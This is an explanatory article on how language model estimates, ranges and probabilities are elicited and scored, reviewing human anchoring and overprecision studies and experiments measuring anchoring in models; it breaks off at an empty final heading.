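# Elicitation order and anchoring effects in language model interval and probability estimates

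## How a language model gives an estimate, a range or a probability, and how each is scored

Elicitation means asking a person or a model for an estimate, or for a statement of uncertainty, by a fixed procedure. Statisticians and psychologists developed its methods with human experts, and people now make the same requests of large language models. A request may be for a best estimate of a quantity, for a range that should contain the true value with a chosen probability (the nominal level, often 90%), or for the probability that an event will happen or that an answer is right. The reply depends on the question, but also on which of several quantities the model has to give first (the elicitation order) and on whether a number precedes the estimate. Psychologists call such a number an anchor, and the shift of the estimate towards it an anchoring effect.

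*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a financial analyst who has to estimate the size of the market for a young company, and describes a similar need for estimates in healthcare, public policy and science. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave models 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025 (117.6 million ounces). Errors matter because people act on the estimates. Suppose a hospital asks a model how many flu patients to expect next week. The model gives a best estimate of 50 and a 90% range of 40 to 60, the hospital staffs for 60, and 65 arrive. One miss proves little, since a 90% range should miss one time in ten. But if the model's ranges miss far more often than that, the hospital can't tell from the reply. In *QuantSightBench*, even the best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave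 90% ranges that contained the true value only 79.1% of the time.

### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given all the text so far, which approximates $P(X_t \mid X_1, \dots, X_{t-1})$. A sampling procedure then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the step repeats. The text so far includes the model's own words as well as the user's. If the model writes "50" as its best estimate before giving a lower bound, that 50 is an input to the lower bound, much as a 50 in the question would have been. Numbers in the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer are also inputs to the answer.

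Call the question $q$, the best estimate $m$, the lower bound $l$ and the upper bound $u$. A model that has to give the best estimate first produces its three numbers with probability

$$p(m,l,u \mid q) = p(m \mid q)\; p(l \mid m,q)\; p(u \mid m,l,q).$$

With the bounds first, the product is

$$p(l \mid q)\; p(u \mid l,q)\; p(m \mid l,u,q).$$

The chain rule of probability makes these two products equal if all the terms come from one joint distribution over the three numbers, so each number has the same distribution in either order. Single answers will still vary because sampling is random, but the average lower bound over many runs should be the same. Suppose the hospital's model, when asked for its best estimate first, gives an estimate of 50 with a lower bound of 40 half the time, and an estimate of 60 with a lower bound of 46 the other half. Its average lower bound is 43. If the same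 model averages 38 when asked for the lower bound first, and there are enough runs to rule out chance, the gap of five patients is an order effect, which can be detected without knowing how many patients actually came.

A model that writes from left to right defines a valid joint distribution over strings of text. "Best estimate 50, lower bound 40" and "lower bound 40, best estimate 50" are different strings that follow different requests, so the model can treat them differently without violating the laws of probability. But an order effect does count against the assumption that the numbers reflect a single underlying opinion, which most users of such numbers rely on.

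On ordinary text, some language models come fairly close to order-independence and others do not. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, proved that a true joint distribution gives a passage the same total probability in every order. They then trained 27 small GPT-2-type models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, some with the text running forwards, some backwards and some in a scrambled order. The forward and backward models agreed almost perfectly on which passages were hard to predict (correlations above 0.99). The forward models did slightly better than the backward ones, by a margin that grew with model size, and the scrambled models did much worse than both.

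Those studies used a separate model for each order, so they tell us more about learning than about answering. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) is more relevant because it uses one model that can fill in a passage in any order. For the same fixed passages, the average log-probability per token ranged from −3.00 going left to right to −3.49 in the worst order, a factor of about 1.6 in probability per token. *CONTESTS* (2024) covers a simpler case, in which a model can fill two blanks in either order. Among models that write from left to right, the discrepancies between the two orders grew with model size. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked for probabilities directly and found that the order of asking substantially changed the answers of GPT-4o and a Claude model.

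When the order of observations in a prompt carries no information (statisticians then call the data exchangeable), a forecaster who follows Bayes' rule must also make the same prediction whatever order they arrive in. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) reports that the leading models of that year violated a necessary condition for this. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) quantify how such violations affect log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The expected excess loss from using a single order equals the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orders, plus an additional loss due to order effects. Asking in several orders and averaging the predictions removes some of that additional loss.

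### What the model writes, what it computes, and how its answers scatter

Researchers can estimate a model's uncertainty in three ways. They can ask the model to write a probability as text, which is called verbalized confidence. If they have access to the model's internals, they can read the token probabilities. They can also ask the same question many times and check how much the answers agree, which doesn't require access to the internals but takes more compute.

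A model's token probabilities, the agreement between its sampled answers and the percentage it writes measure different things. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared them on multiple-choice questions in 23 variants of open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to D to sum to one, measured agreement as the share of ten sampled answers that matched the most common one, and asked the model for a percentage. The token probabilities matched the share of right answers best, followed by agreement and then the written percentages, which clustered at multiples of five.

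Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities lost their advantage when the answer options were removed. With free-form answers, the average token probability did worse than hedging words such as "probably", which the researchers attributed to the average tracking the fluency of the text. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long, but it also shows that the same answer gets a very different value after different preceding text. For numerical estimates, a probability of 0.3 that the model writes "50" is also not a 30% chance that 50 patients will come, because the remaining probability may be on "about 50", which is nearly the same estimate, or on "200", which is a very different one.

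The written number is itself one draw from a distribution. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the model's confidence begins with "0." and the method reads off the probability $P(d)$ of each of the ten digits that could follow, then takes the average

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

If the digit 7 has probability 0.2, the digit 8 has 0.5 and the digit 9 has 0.3, then $c$ is 0.86, while any single reply would show 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Repeated ratings also reveal this variation without access to the digit probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), two confidence ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.63, so they were only partly stable. The token probabilities of the answer explained 4.9% of the variation in the stated confidence, so a written percentage is not a readout of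 those probabilities.

The spread of repeated samples depends partly on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution they are drawn from. At a temperature near zero, a model may write 50 almost every time, even if 50 is a poor estimate. Tightly clustered answers are therefore weak evidence that the true value is near them.

### Scoring a range

The obvious check on a set of ranges is coverage, the share that contain the true value. If 63 out of 100 ranges do, coverage is 63%. Ranges with a nominal level of 90% should have a coverage near 90%. Overprecision means that they are too narrow for their level, so that coverage falls below it.

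A forecaster can achieve high coverage with useless ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko note that a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the truth. Requiring coverage of exactly 90% does not help much, because a forecaster can give that infinite range on nine questions out of ten and an obviously wrong range on the tenth.

Coverage does not measure sharpness, which is how narrow the ranges or distributions are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes sharpness from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. The paper recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. In one of its examples, a quantity varies around a mean that changes every day. A forecaster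 who sees the day's mean can give 90% ranges about 3.3 units wide. Another, who ignores it and uses the long-run distribution every day, needs ranges about 4.7 units wide. Both forecasters' ranges have 90% coverage, but the first forecaster's are more useful because they are narrower.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, puts width and misses into one number. Write $y$ for the true value and $\alpha$ for the probability left outside the range, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ for a 90% range. Then

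$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u),$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Lower is better. (Some statisticians reverse the sign and make higher better.) The hospital's range of 40 to 60 is 20 wide and missed the true 65 by 5, so it scores $20 + (2/0.1) \times 5 = 120$. A range of 30 to 70 would have scored 40, its width, with no penalty. Had 55 patients come, the narrow range would have won by 20 to 40. The turning point is at 61 patients: the penalty is so steep that a miss by a single patient already uses up everything the narrower range had saved.

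The factor $2/\alpha$ determines where a forecaster should set the bounds. Raising the upper bound by one small unit always adds one unit to the width, and it reduces the penalty by $2/\alpha$ units if the true value lies above the bound. This improves the expected score as long as the probability that the true value lies above the bound exceeds $\alpha/2$, which is 5% for a 90% range. The best upper bound therefore leaves exactly 5% above it, and by the same argument the best lower bound leaves 5% below it. Forecasters cannot improve their average score by stating bounds other than the ones they believe in, and a score with this property is called proper.

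Asking for the 5th and 95th percentiles avoids an ambiguity in asking for "a 90% range". The interval score suits what *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) calls the equal-tailed interval, which here leaves out 5% of the probability on each side. But many other ranges also contain 90%. For a skewed quantity, such as the funding that start-ups raise, the shortest one may begin close to zero and leave nearly all of the missing 10% at the top. A model that gave this range would have answered the request correctly but would still tend to score worse.

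*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that interval scores can differ widely between methods with nearly the same coverage. It compares three methods for producing 95% ranges on a simulated series whose volatility changes from step to step, with 100,000 ranges for each method. The method that used the true distribution at each step had 95.01% coverage and an average interval score of 9.55, with the sign turned so that lower is better. The method that ignored the latest value of the series had 95.08% coverage and scored 16.09. The third had 94.98% coverage and scored 10.64. Its ranges were the narrowest on average, but it scored worse than the first because they shrank to a point just when the series was most volatile.

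An interval score is in the units of the quantity being estimated, so in an average over many questions, a forecast in millions outweighs one in single digits. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before scoring, which works only for positive quantities. On that scale, the hospital's range scores about 2.0 and the wider one about 0.85.

A model can also state a whole distribution. Renda and colleagues let models choose a type of distribution and its parameters (the models picked normal, beta or log-normal ones) and scored the result with the continuous ranked probability score,

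$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}(x \ge y)\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $F(x)$ is the stated probability that the quantity is at most $x$. Lower is better here too. If the distribution puts everything on one number $m$, the integral reduces to the absolute error $|m-y|$, the usual score for a plain best estimate, so this score can compare a model that states a distribution with one that gives a single figure.

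### Scoring a probability

In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked models how likely each of 1,367 real events was, rather than whether it would happen, because they considered future events partly random. Counting correct yes-or-no predictions would also treat a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one.

The standard score goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its usual form for yes-or-no events, with stated probabilities $p_i$ and outcomes $o_i$ equal to 1 or 0, it is

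$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and a forecaster who always states 50% scores 0.25. If the event's real probability is $r$, the expected score of a forecast $p$ is $(p-r)^2 + r(1-r)$. The second term comes from the randomness of the event and does not depend on the forecast. The first is zero only at $p = r$, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the forecast equals the real probability. This makes the Brier score proper as well. Researchers score a model's confidence in its answers the same way, with $o_i = 1$ for a right answer.

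Because that one number mixes calibration with the difficulty of the questions, many papers add the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and actual frequency. To estimate it, one sorts the $N$ forecasts into $B$ bins by stated probability and computes

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$, $\text{conf}(b)$ their average stated probability, and $\text{acc}(b)$ the share that came true. Take ten answers at 90% confidence, of which seven are right, and ten at 60%, of which six are right. The gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.1.

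ECE's weakness is its use of bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that opposite errors can cancel within a bin. If answers at 72% confidence are right 82% of the time, and equally many answers at 78% are right 68% of the time, average confidence and accuracy in a bin from 70% to 80% are both 75%, so the measured error is zero. ECE also changes with the number of bins, so comparing figures from papers that binned differently is of little use. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) adds that uniformly high confidence produces a misleadingly low ECE when accuracy is high. A model that assigns 95% to every answer and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong 5%.

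The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a right answer has a higher confidence than a wrong one, with 0.5 being chance level. It depends only on the ranking, so halving every stated probability would leave it unchanged but ruin the calibration. In the models Terranova and colleagues studied, instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, generally improved the ranking by token probabilities and by repeated samples but made their calibration worse, while the calibration of verbalized confidence improved.

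## Anchoring, narrow ranges and question order in people

Researchers who call a language model's anchoring "humanlike" are comparing it with experiments on people that go back to Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). The two psychologists argued that people estimate uncertain quantities with mental shortcuts that usually work well but sometimes lead to severe and systematic errors. In their best-known demonstration, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among people who saw a 65.

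### Measuring the pull of a number

The wheel experiment combined an obviously irrelevant number with a question that made people think about that number. Many later experimenters used only the comparison question. In an example from *What have I just done?*, people give larger estimates of the Mississippi River's length after being asked whether it is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles than after being asked the same question about 70 miles.

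The other standard design drops the comparison question and only exposes people to an irrelevant number before they estimate. This is a harder test because participants have no reason to consider the number as a possible answer. In a milder version, Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, showed participants another person's estimates, which they were free to ignore, and asked for ranges. The correlation between the midpoints of those ranges and the numbers shown was between 0.38 and 0.53, compared with roughly zero for numbers participants had not seen. But someone else's estimate carries some information, so following it is not clearly a mistake.

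Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, put the comparison design on a common scale. A calibration group first estimates each quantity without any anchor. The experimenter takes the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors, and gives each to a new group. The anchoring index is then

$$\text{AI} = \frac{\text{median}_{\text{high}} - \text{median}_{\text{low}}}{\text{anchor}_{\text{high}} - \text{anchor}_{\text{low}}}.$$

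Suppose the anchors are 500 and 2,500, and the groups' median estimates are 900 and 1,500. The index is 600/2,000, or 0.3, so the medians differed by 30% of the distance between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the medians differed by as much as the anchors did. The index in the wheel of fortune experiment was 20/55, or about 0.36.

The index depends on the choice of anchors. If the high anchor had been 10,000 and the medians had stayed the same, the index would have fallen to 0.06, which is a good reason to base the anchors on the estimates people give without one. The index also doesn't show how much effect each anchor had. If the calibration group's median was 1,000, the low anchor moved the estimate a fifth of the way from that median to the anchor, and the high anchor moved it a third of the way.

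### Why people follow anchors

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the anchor and stop adjusting once they reach a value that seems plausible. Someone who thinks that anything from 900 to 1,500 is plausible will stop near 900 when starting from 500, and near 1,500 when starting from 2,500.

A rival explanation is that the anchor changes what people remember. Welsh and Begg (2018), in *More-or-less elicitation (MOLE)*, give the example of being asked whether Mount Everest is higher than 5,000 metres. Someone who considers 5,000 as a possible answer may first recall mountains of about that height, and then base their estimate on this biased sample of evidence. Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024), in *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, describe two more explanations. A small anchor may make other numbers feel larger,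 as a room feels warmer to someone coming in from the cold. Participants may also take the anchor as a hint from the experimenter, which would be reasonable when they know little.

Anchoring may also be a rational use of limited effort. Suppose that a person would arrive at 1,000 after unlimited thought, that each adjustment halves the remaining distance to 1,000, and that an adjustment is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by more than 50. Starting from 500, the first three adjustments reduce the error by 250, 125 and about 63. A fourth would reduce it by only 31, so the person stops at about 940. A person who starts from 2,500 stops at about 1,090. Both estimates are biased towards the anchor, even though both people made every adjustment that was worth the effort. On this account, anchoring should shrink as accuracy becomes more valuable. Holm and colleagues paid participants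 up to $5 for accurate estimates and still measured an index of 0.53, though $5 may be too little to motivate much extra thought.

The wheel of fortune result suggests that hints don't explain the whole effect, since nobody could reasonably take a random number for a hint. Hints may still explain part of it. Holm and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments on what people would pay for things, in which explicitly random anchors had weaker effects. The other explanations are hard to distinguish using estimates alone because they all predict a shift in the same direction.

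### Ranges that are too narrow

Moore and Healy (2008) report in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* that people's 90% ranges contain the right answer less than 50% of the time. Ranges miss most often for things people know little about. In Block and Harper's first experiment, 100 psychology students gave 50% ranges. Coverage was 49.3% for familiar quantities, such as the number of spokes on a bicycle wheel, almost exactly the intended 50%. It was 28.7% for unfamiliar ones, such as the area of Singapore, and a printed warning against overconfidence raised it only to 38.3%.

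In their later experiments, Block and Harper asked some groups for 50% ranges and others for 90% ranges on unfamiliar quantities. At both levels, about 35% of the ranges contained the true value. The groups were made up of different people answering partly different questions, but the 90% ranges should still have contained the true value much more often if participants had taken the requested confidence level seriously.

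Tversky and Kahneman had already found that the direction of the error can depend on how the question is asked. They asked one group for a low value that the truth had a 10% chance of falling below and a high value that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The truth fell beyond a given value 24% of the time, which Block and Harper convert into 52% coverage for an 80% range. A second group received the first group's median values and estimated the probabilities. They gave an average of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time, so they were too cautious, whereas the first group had been too confident.

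Some of what looks like overconfidence may be a misunderstanding of the request. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author argue that people answer a request for a range as they would in conversation, where they give up some accuracy to be more informative. For example, a guest who promises to arrive "between 5 and 8" is probably right, but the range is too wide to help the cook much. The essay cites an experiment in which people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were correct. Their average estimate was six, but people who had followed the instructions should have said nine. The essay also cites a comparison of two ways of eliciting 80% ranges. When people stated the range as a whole, it contained the true value 39% of the time. When they separately gave a value that was probably too low and one that was probably too high, the figure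 was 57%. Moving a single bound closer to the middle doesn't make it more informative, so on this theory people have less reason to do it.

The theory does not explain all of the overprecision, since 57% is still far below 80%. People are also overprecise when they choose their own confidence level. Welsh and Begg asked students for the minimum and maximum number of circles on a screen and then for their confidence in that range. Their confidence averaged about 75%, but fewer than 30% of the ranges contained the true number. The task was unusually hard, and with direct questions the students' estimates were barely related to the true numbers, so the gap may be a different size in other tasks.

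A commenter on the essay objected that people who understand what a 90% range is, and who are paid for good calibration, would be irrational to give narrow ranges. The essay's other author replied that most studies do not pay for calibration, and doubted that there is a correct way to do so. But paying people by the interval score is one correct way. An experiment that explained this score to people and paid them by it would be a fairer test of whether they can give wider ranges when they want to.

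### Best estimate first or bounds first

If people set their bounds by adjusting too little from a best estimate, the order of the questions should matter. Block and Harper quote an imagined example from 1974 in which someone estimates that the United States imported about 900,000 cars in 1968, then sets a 98% range by adding and subtracting a few hundred thousand. Writing down the 900,000 first should make people adjust even less, or at best change nothing if they already have such a number in mind.

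Block and Harper, by contrast, found that people gave wider ranges and had higher coverage when they first wrote down a best estimate. In their fifth experiment, 120 people gave 90% ranges for ten unfamiliar quantities. Coverage was 34.5% for those who gave only a range, 35.0% for those who had to think of a best estimate without writing it down, and 43.8% for those who had to write one down first. On average, the upper bound was 5.6 times the lower one in the group that wrote down an estimate, compared with 3.9 times in the group that gave only a range. In the sixth experiment, seeing another person's best estimate did not raise coverage, which was 34.8% with no best estimate, 45.2% with the participant's own and 30.8% with another person's.

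The sixth experiment also suggests why. Some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.3 for people who had given no best estimate, 3.5 for those who had just written one and 5.1 for those who had read someone else's. People seem to become more aware of how little they know when they have to commit to a number, and more confident when they are given one.

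These experiments provide limited evidence about order. They compared asking for a best estimate before the range with not asking for one, but never tested asking for it after the range. The benefit could come from asking for three numbers instead of two.

Most formal protocols for expert elicitation ask for the bounds first. In the four-step method, which dates from 2010, an expert gives the lowest realistic value, then the highest, then a best estimate, and finally the probability that the range contains the truth. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) uses the same order with groups, and SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also asks for bounds before a best estimate. This order is meant to make experts consider more evidence and keep them from anchoring on their own best estimate. But the bounds may still bias that estimate, because ranges can be anchors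 too. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments in which a range in the question, such as a computer price of $800 to $1,200, shifted people's answers about as much as a single number did. Those ranges came from the experimenter, though, and people may treat their own bounds differently.

Because experts in the four-step method choose their own confidence levels, analysts rescale the ranges to a common level before comparing them. With best estimate $B$, bounds $L$ and $U$, stated confidence $C$ and target level $S$, the new bounds are

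$$L' = B - (B-L)\,\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\,\frac{S}{C}.$$

If an expert's best estimate is 50 flu patients and they are 70% confident in a range of 40 to 60, scaling the range linearly to 90% confidence gives about 37 to 63. This scaling is only a rule of thumb. If the expert's beliefs followed a normal distribution, the 90% range would be about 34 to 66.

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020) directly tested the protocols' order in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*. They ran three online experiments, whose final samples totaled 550 Canadian and American adults. Each participant answered 18 questions whose answers were percentages, such as what share of an adult's bones are in the head. Some questions were about the other participants, so nobody could look up the answers. One group gave a best estimate and then a lower bound, an upper bound and a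 confidence level. The other group gave the range and confidence level first and the best estimate last.

| Experiment | Order | Average error of best estimate (points) | Average width of range (points) | Coverage after rescaling to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (179 people) | Best estimate first | 22.1 | 42.0 | 62.4% |
| | Best estimate last | 20.5 | 42.7 | 67.6% |
| 1b (217 people) | Best estimate first | 21.6 | 43.6 | 67.5% |
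| | Best estimate last | 19.7 | 41.4 | 67.1% |
| 2 (154 people) | Best estimate first | 21.5 | 38.6 | 60.5% |
| | Best estimate last | 20.1 | 41.9 | 64.3% |

Order had no significant effect on the width of people's ranges, their confidence in them or their coverage. All the groups were overprecise. Their average confidence was roughly 75%, so the linear rescaling to 80% changed the ranges little and cannot explain most of the shortfall in coverage.

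The result for the best estimates is less clear. Mandel and colleagues tested three kinds of question in each of three experiments, and eight of the nine differences in accuracy were not significant. But in all nine, errors were smaller when the best estimate came last. Pooled over the experiments, the advantage was 0.285 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.117 to 0.453. That looks like a small benefit rather than none, a reduction in error of one and a half to two percentage points. Mandel and colleagues doubt that it justifies asking three extra questions when only a good best estimate is needed. When the range is needed anyway, asking for it first adds no questions.

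The participants were not experts, and they were paid the same regardless of how well they did. The percentage scale had natural limits of 0 and 100, which many quantities lack. Every slider also started at the lowest value on its scale, which may have anchored both groups.

Other studies of order have mixed results. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Soll and Klayman in which coverage was the same whether people gave the best estimate before, between or after the bounds. Welsh and Begg did not reproduce the benefit that Block and Harper found. Coverage did not differ significantly between their students who gave a best guess before their range and those who gave only a range. Welsh and Begg also cite studies in which giving a best estimate narrowed the range, and one in which its effect depended on expertise. The evidence that order changes the width of people's ranges is therefore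 weak. Asking for the two bounds separately seems to matter more. It raised coverage from 39% to 57% in the comparison that Mandelkern's essay cites.

### Asking for a distribution, or for comparisons

Researchers can also get around the problem by not asking for bounds. Hu and Simmons (2023) describe an interface that divides the full scale of possible outcomes into bins, and people state how likely each bin is. The researcher can then calculate a range from the answers. In a Carnegie Mellon University dissertation, Haran found that these ranges contained the truth significantly more often than 90% ranges that people stated directly, or ranges made from their 5th and 95th percentiles. The method leaves less room for the conversational habit of naming a short range, because participants only give probabilities.

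Holm and colleagues tested whether asking for a distribution also reduces anchoring. They asked 732 people in the United States about the price of a night in a four-star hotel in Rome on a particular Saturday. Four of the five groups first said whether the average price was higher or lower than an anchor, either $134 or $546. Some people then estimated the average, and others drew a histogram of the prices with 16 bins from $0 to $799. The mean direct estimate was $292 after the low anchor and $481 after the high one. The averages implied by the histograms were $339 and $418, a gap less than half as large. The anchoring index was 0.53 for direct estimates and 0.16 for histograms.

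Drawing a histogram may make people consider more values, or it may make the answer less similar to the anchor. The scale could also have contributed, since its midpoint is about $400 and the histogram answers were closer to that midpoint than the direct answers were, both above and below it.

The anchors also made the distributions narrower. The average standard deviation fell from $151 without an anchor to $141 with the low anchor and $134 with the high one. An anchor can therefore make people more certain as well as shift their estimates. The low anchor also made people's histograms more accurate, because people without an anchor overestimated the true average price of $279.50 and the low anchor brought their estimates down.

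Welsh and Begg's More-Or-Less Elicitation (MOLE) goes further and never asks people to produce a number for the quantity. A computer starts with a range wide enough to include any reasonable answer and draws two values from it at random. The participant picks the one that seems closer to the truth and states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100%. If someone shown 100 and 200 picks 100 with complete certainty, the program removes everything above the midpoint, 150. After ten such rounds, the remaining values form the person's range. The program calculates the best estimate from the less certain choices. Picking 200 over 100 with 70% confidence counts as an estimate of 170, which is 70% of the way from the rejected value to the chosen one. The program discards estimates from pairs that lay outside the final range and averages the rest. Because people see many values, no single one should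 dominate. The first pair shown had no detectable influence on the final estimates.

In the experiment with circles, about 85% of the MOLE ranges contained the true number, compared with fewer than 30% of the ranges from three direct methods. But the MOLE ranges were 264 circles wide on average, and the direct ones were 72 to 84 wide. The true number always lay between 100 and 300, so a fixed range of 100 to 300, only 200 wide, would have contained it every time. The best estimates are more convincing evidence for the method, because those from MOLE correlated with the true number at 0.64, while those from the direct methods hardly correlated with it.

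Much of the benefit may come from repetition. In a second experiment, Welsh and Begg showed people the same picture ten times, hidden among 30 others, and combined their ten ranges into one. Coverage was 88.9%, compared with 91.2% for MOLE, though MOLE took three minutes instead of seventeen. On 15 general-knowledge questions, MOLE's coverage was 72%, while two direct methods had less than 40%. For ten of those questions, however, the experimenters set the starting range from zero to either two or five times the true answer, which guaranteed that it contained the truth.

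The most realistic test, which did not have that advantage, asked 158 oil company employees to forecast share prices, commodity prices and the weather 7 and 28 days ahead. Welsh and Begg based the starting ranges on current values, past data or natural limits. The range for the price of silver turned out to be too narrow for some participants to get the answer right, and Welsh and Begg dropped that question for the American employees. On the remaining questions, MOLE's coverage was about 17 percentage points higher than that of direct ranges for the Americans, and 17 to 27 points higher for the British. The comparison measured only coverage, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain under a score that also penalises width.

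## How strongly a number in the prompt moves a model's estimate

To run an anchoring experiment on a language model, researchers replace the participants with repeated calls to the model. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which rebuilds human experiments for AI agents, does this with Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. The agents go through the same steps as the 156 Berkeley students, with the same 15 quantities, the same anchors and similar group sizes.

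Other tests set anchors on either side of the true value, as Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) do in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*. One of their questions is how much water the world's avocado growers use in a year. The true value is 6.9 billion cubic metres, the low anchor is 3.65 billion and the high anchor is 10.85 billion. The researchers first ask the model whether the amount is higher or lower than the anchor, and allow only "Higher" or "Lower" as a reply. Then they ask for the amount itself in the same conversation, so the anchor is still in the model's context. They do this 100 times with each anchor, starting a new conversation each time.

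If the median answer were 5.9 after the low anchor and 8.1 after the high one, the anchoring index would be 2.2/7.2, or about 0.31. A t-test gives the probability of a difference in means at least as large as the one observed if the anchor had no effect. Some researchers also use a control prompt without an anchor, which shows how far each anchor moved the estimate.

### Comparison questions and irrelevant numbers

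Huang and colleagues' dataset, SynAnchors, has 60 comparison questions like the one about avocados and 40 questions that follow an irrelevant number. In one of these, a slot machine stops on 114 before the model is asked how much a pelican weighs. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, drafted questions from human examples, and annotators kept those with checkable answers that models were unlikely to have memorised. For instance, they preferred asking how much the Eiffel Tower shrinks in winter (15 centimetres) to asking how tall it is. Some comparison questions call for a judgment, such as what to pay for a cinema ticket, and use a typical answer as the true value.

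The researchers tested 11 models with 100 samples per condition, except that they took only 30 from Qwen3 on the comparison questions to save money. They discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers. A comparison question counted as anchored if the two groups differed significantly (p < 0.05) and the index was above 0.4. For the irrelevant numbers, they compared answers with and without the number and calculated a relative error,

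$$\text{R-Error} = \text{mean}\,\left|\frac{v_{\text{anchor}} - v_{\text{orig}}}{v_{\text{orig}}}\right|.$$

These questions counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error was above 0.2. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | Average index | Comparison questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored | All questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.500 | 50.0% | 61.1% | 60.5% |
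| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.618 | 47.7% | 67.5% | 57.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.606 | 63.0% | 34.2% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.394 | 38.3% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 48.3% | 20.0% | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 36.7% | 12.8% | 27.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.278 | 31.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.321 | 33.3% | 5.0% | 22.0% |

Larger models followed anchors less, and the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, followed them least. The models differed most on irrelevant numbers, which affected Llama-3.2-1B's answers to two thirds of the questions but Qwen3's answers to only one in twenty. Huang and colleagues put the usual human anchoring index at 0.4 to 0.6 and conclude that most models anchor at least as strongly as people, but this is true of only six of the eleven. GPT-4o and both reasoning models were below the human range.

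To find out where in the network an anchor has its effect, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. They first ran an anchored prompt normally and stored the model's internal activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the tokens of interest, which disturbed the prediction. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the stored activation of one token at one layer. If the prediction moves back towards the original, it depends on that token at that layer. With $P$ as the predicted distribution over the next token, they measured this recovery as

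$$\Delta D_{KL} = D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{noisy}}) - D_{KL}(P_{\text{clean}} \parallel P_{\text{restored}}).$$

The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the prediction only in layers before the middle, and no more than the words naming the quantity did. The model's own reply of "Higher" or "Lower" had little effect. The anchor's effect, which Huang and colleagues call shallow, could still be hard to remove, because later layers may carry its influence at other positions in the text. Huang and colleagues patched only ten questions, all of which had already counted as anchored.

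### Predictions from alleged experts

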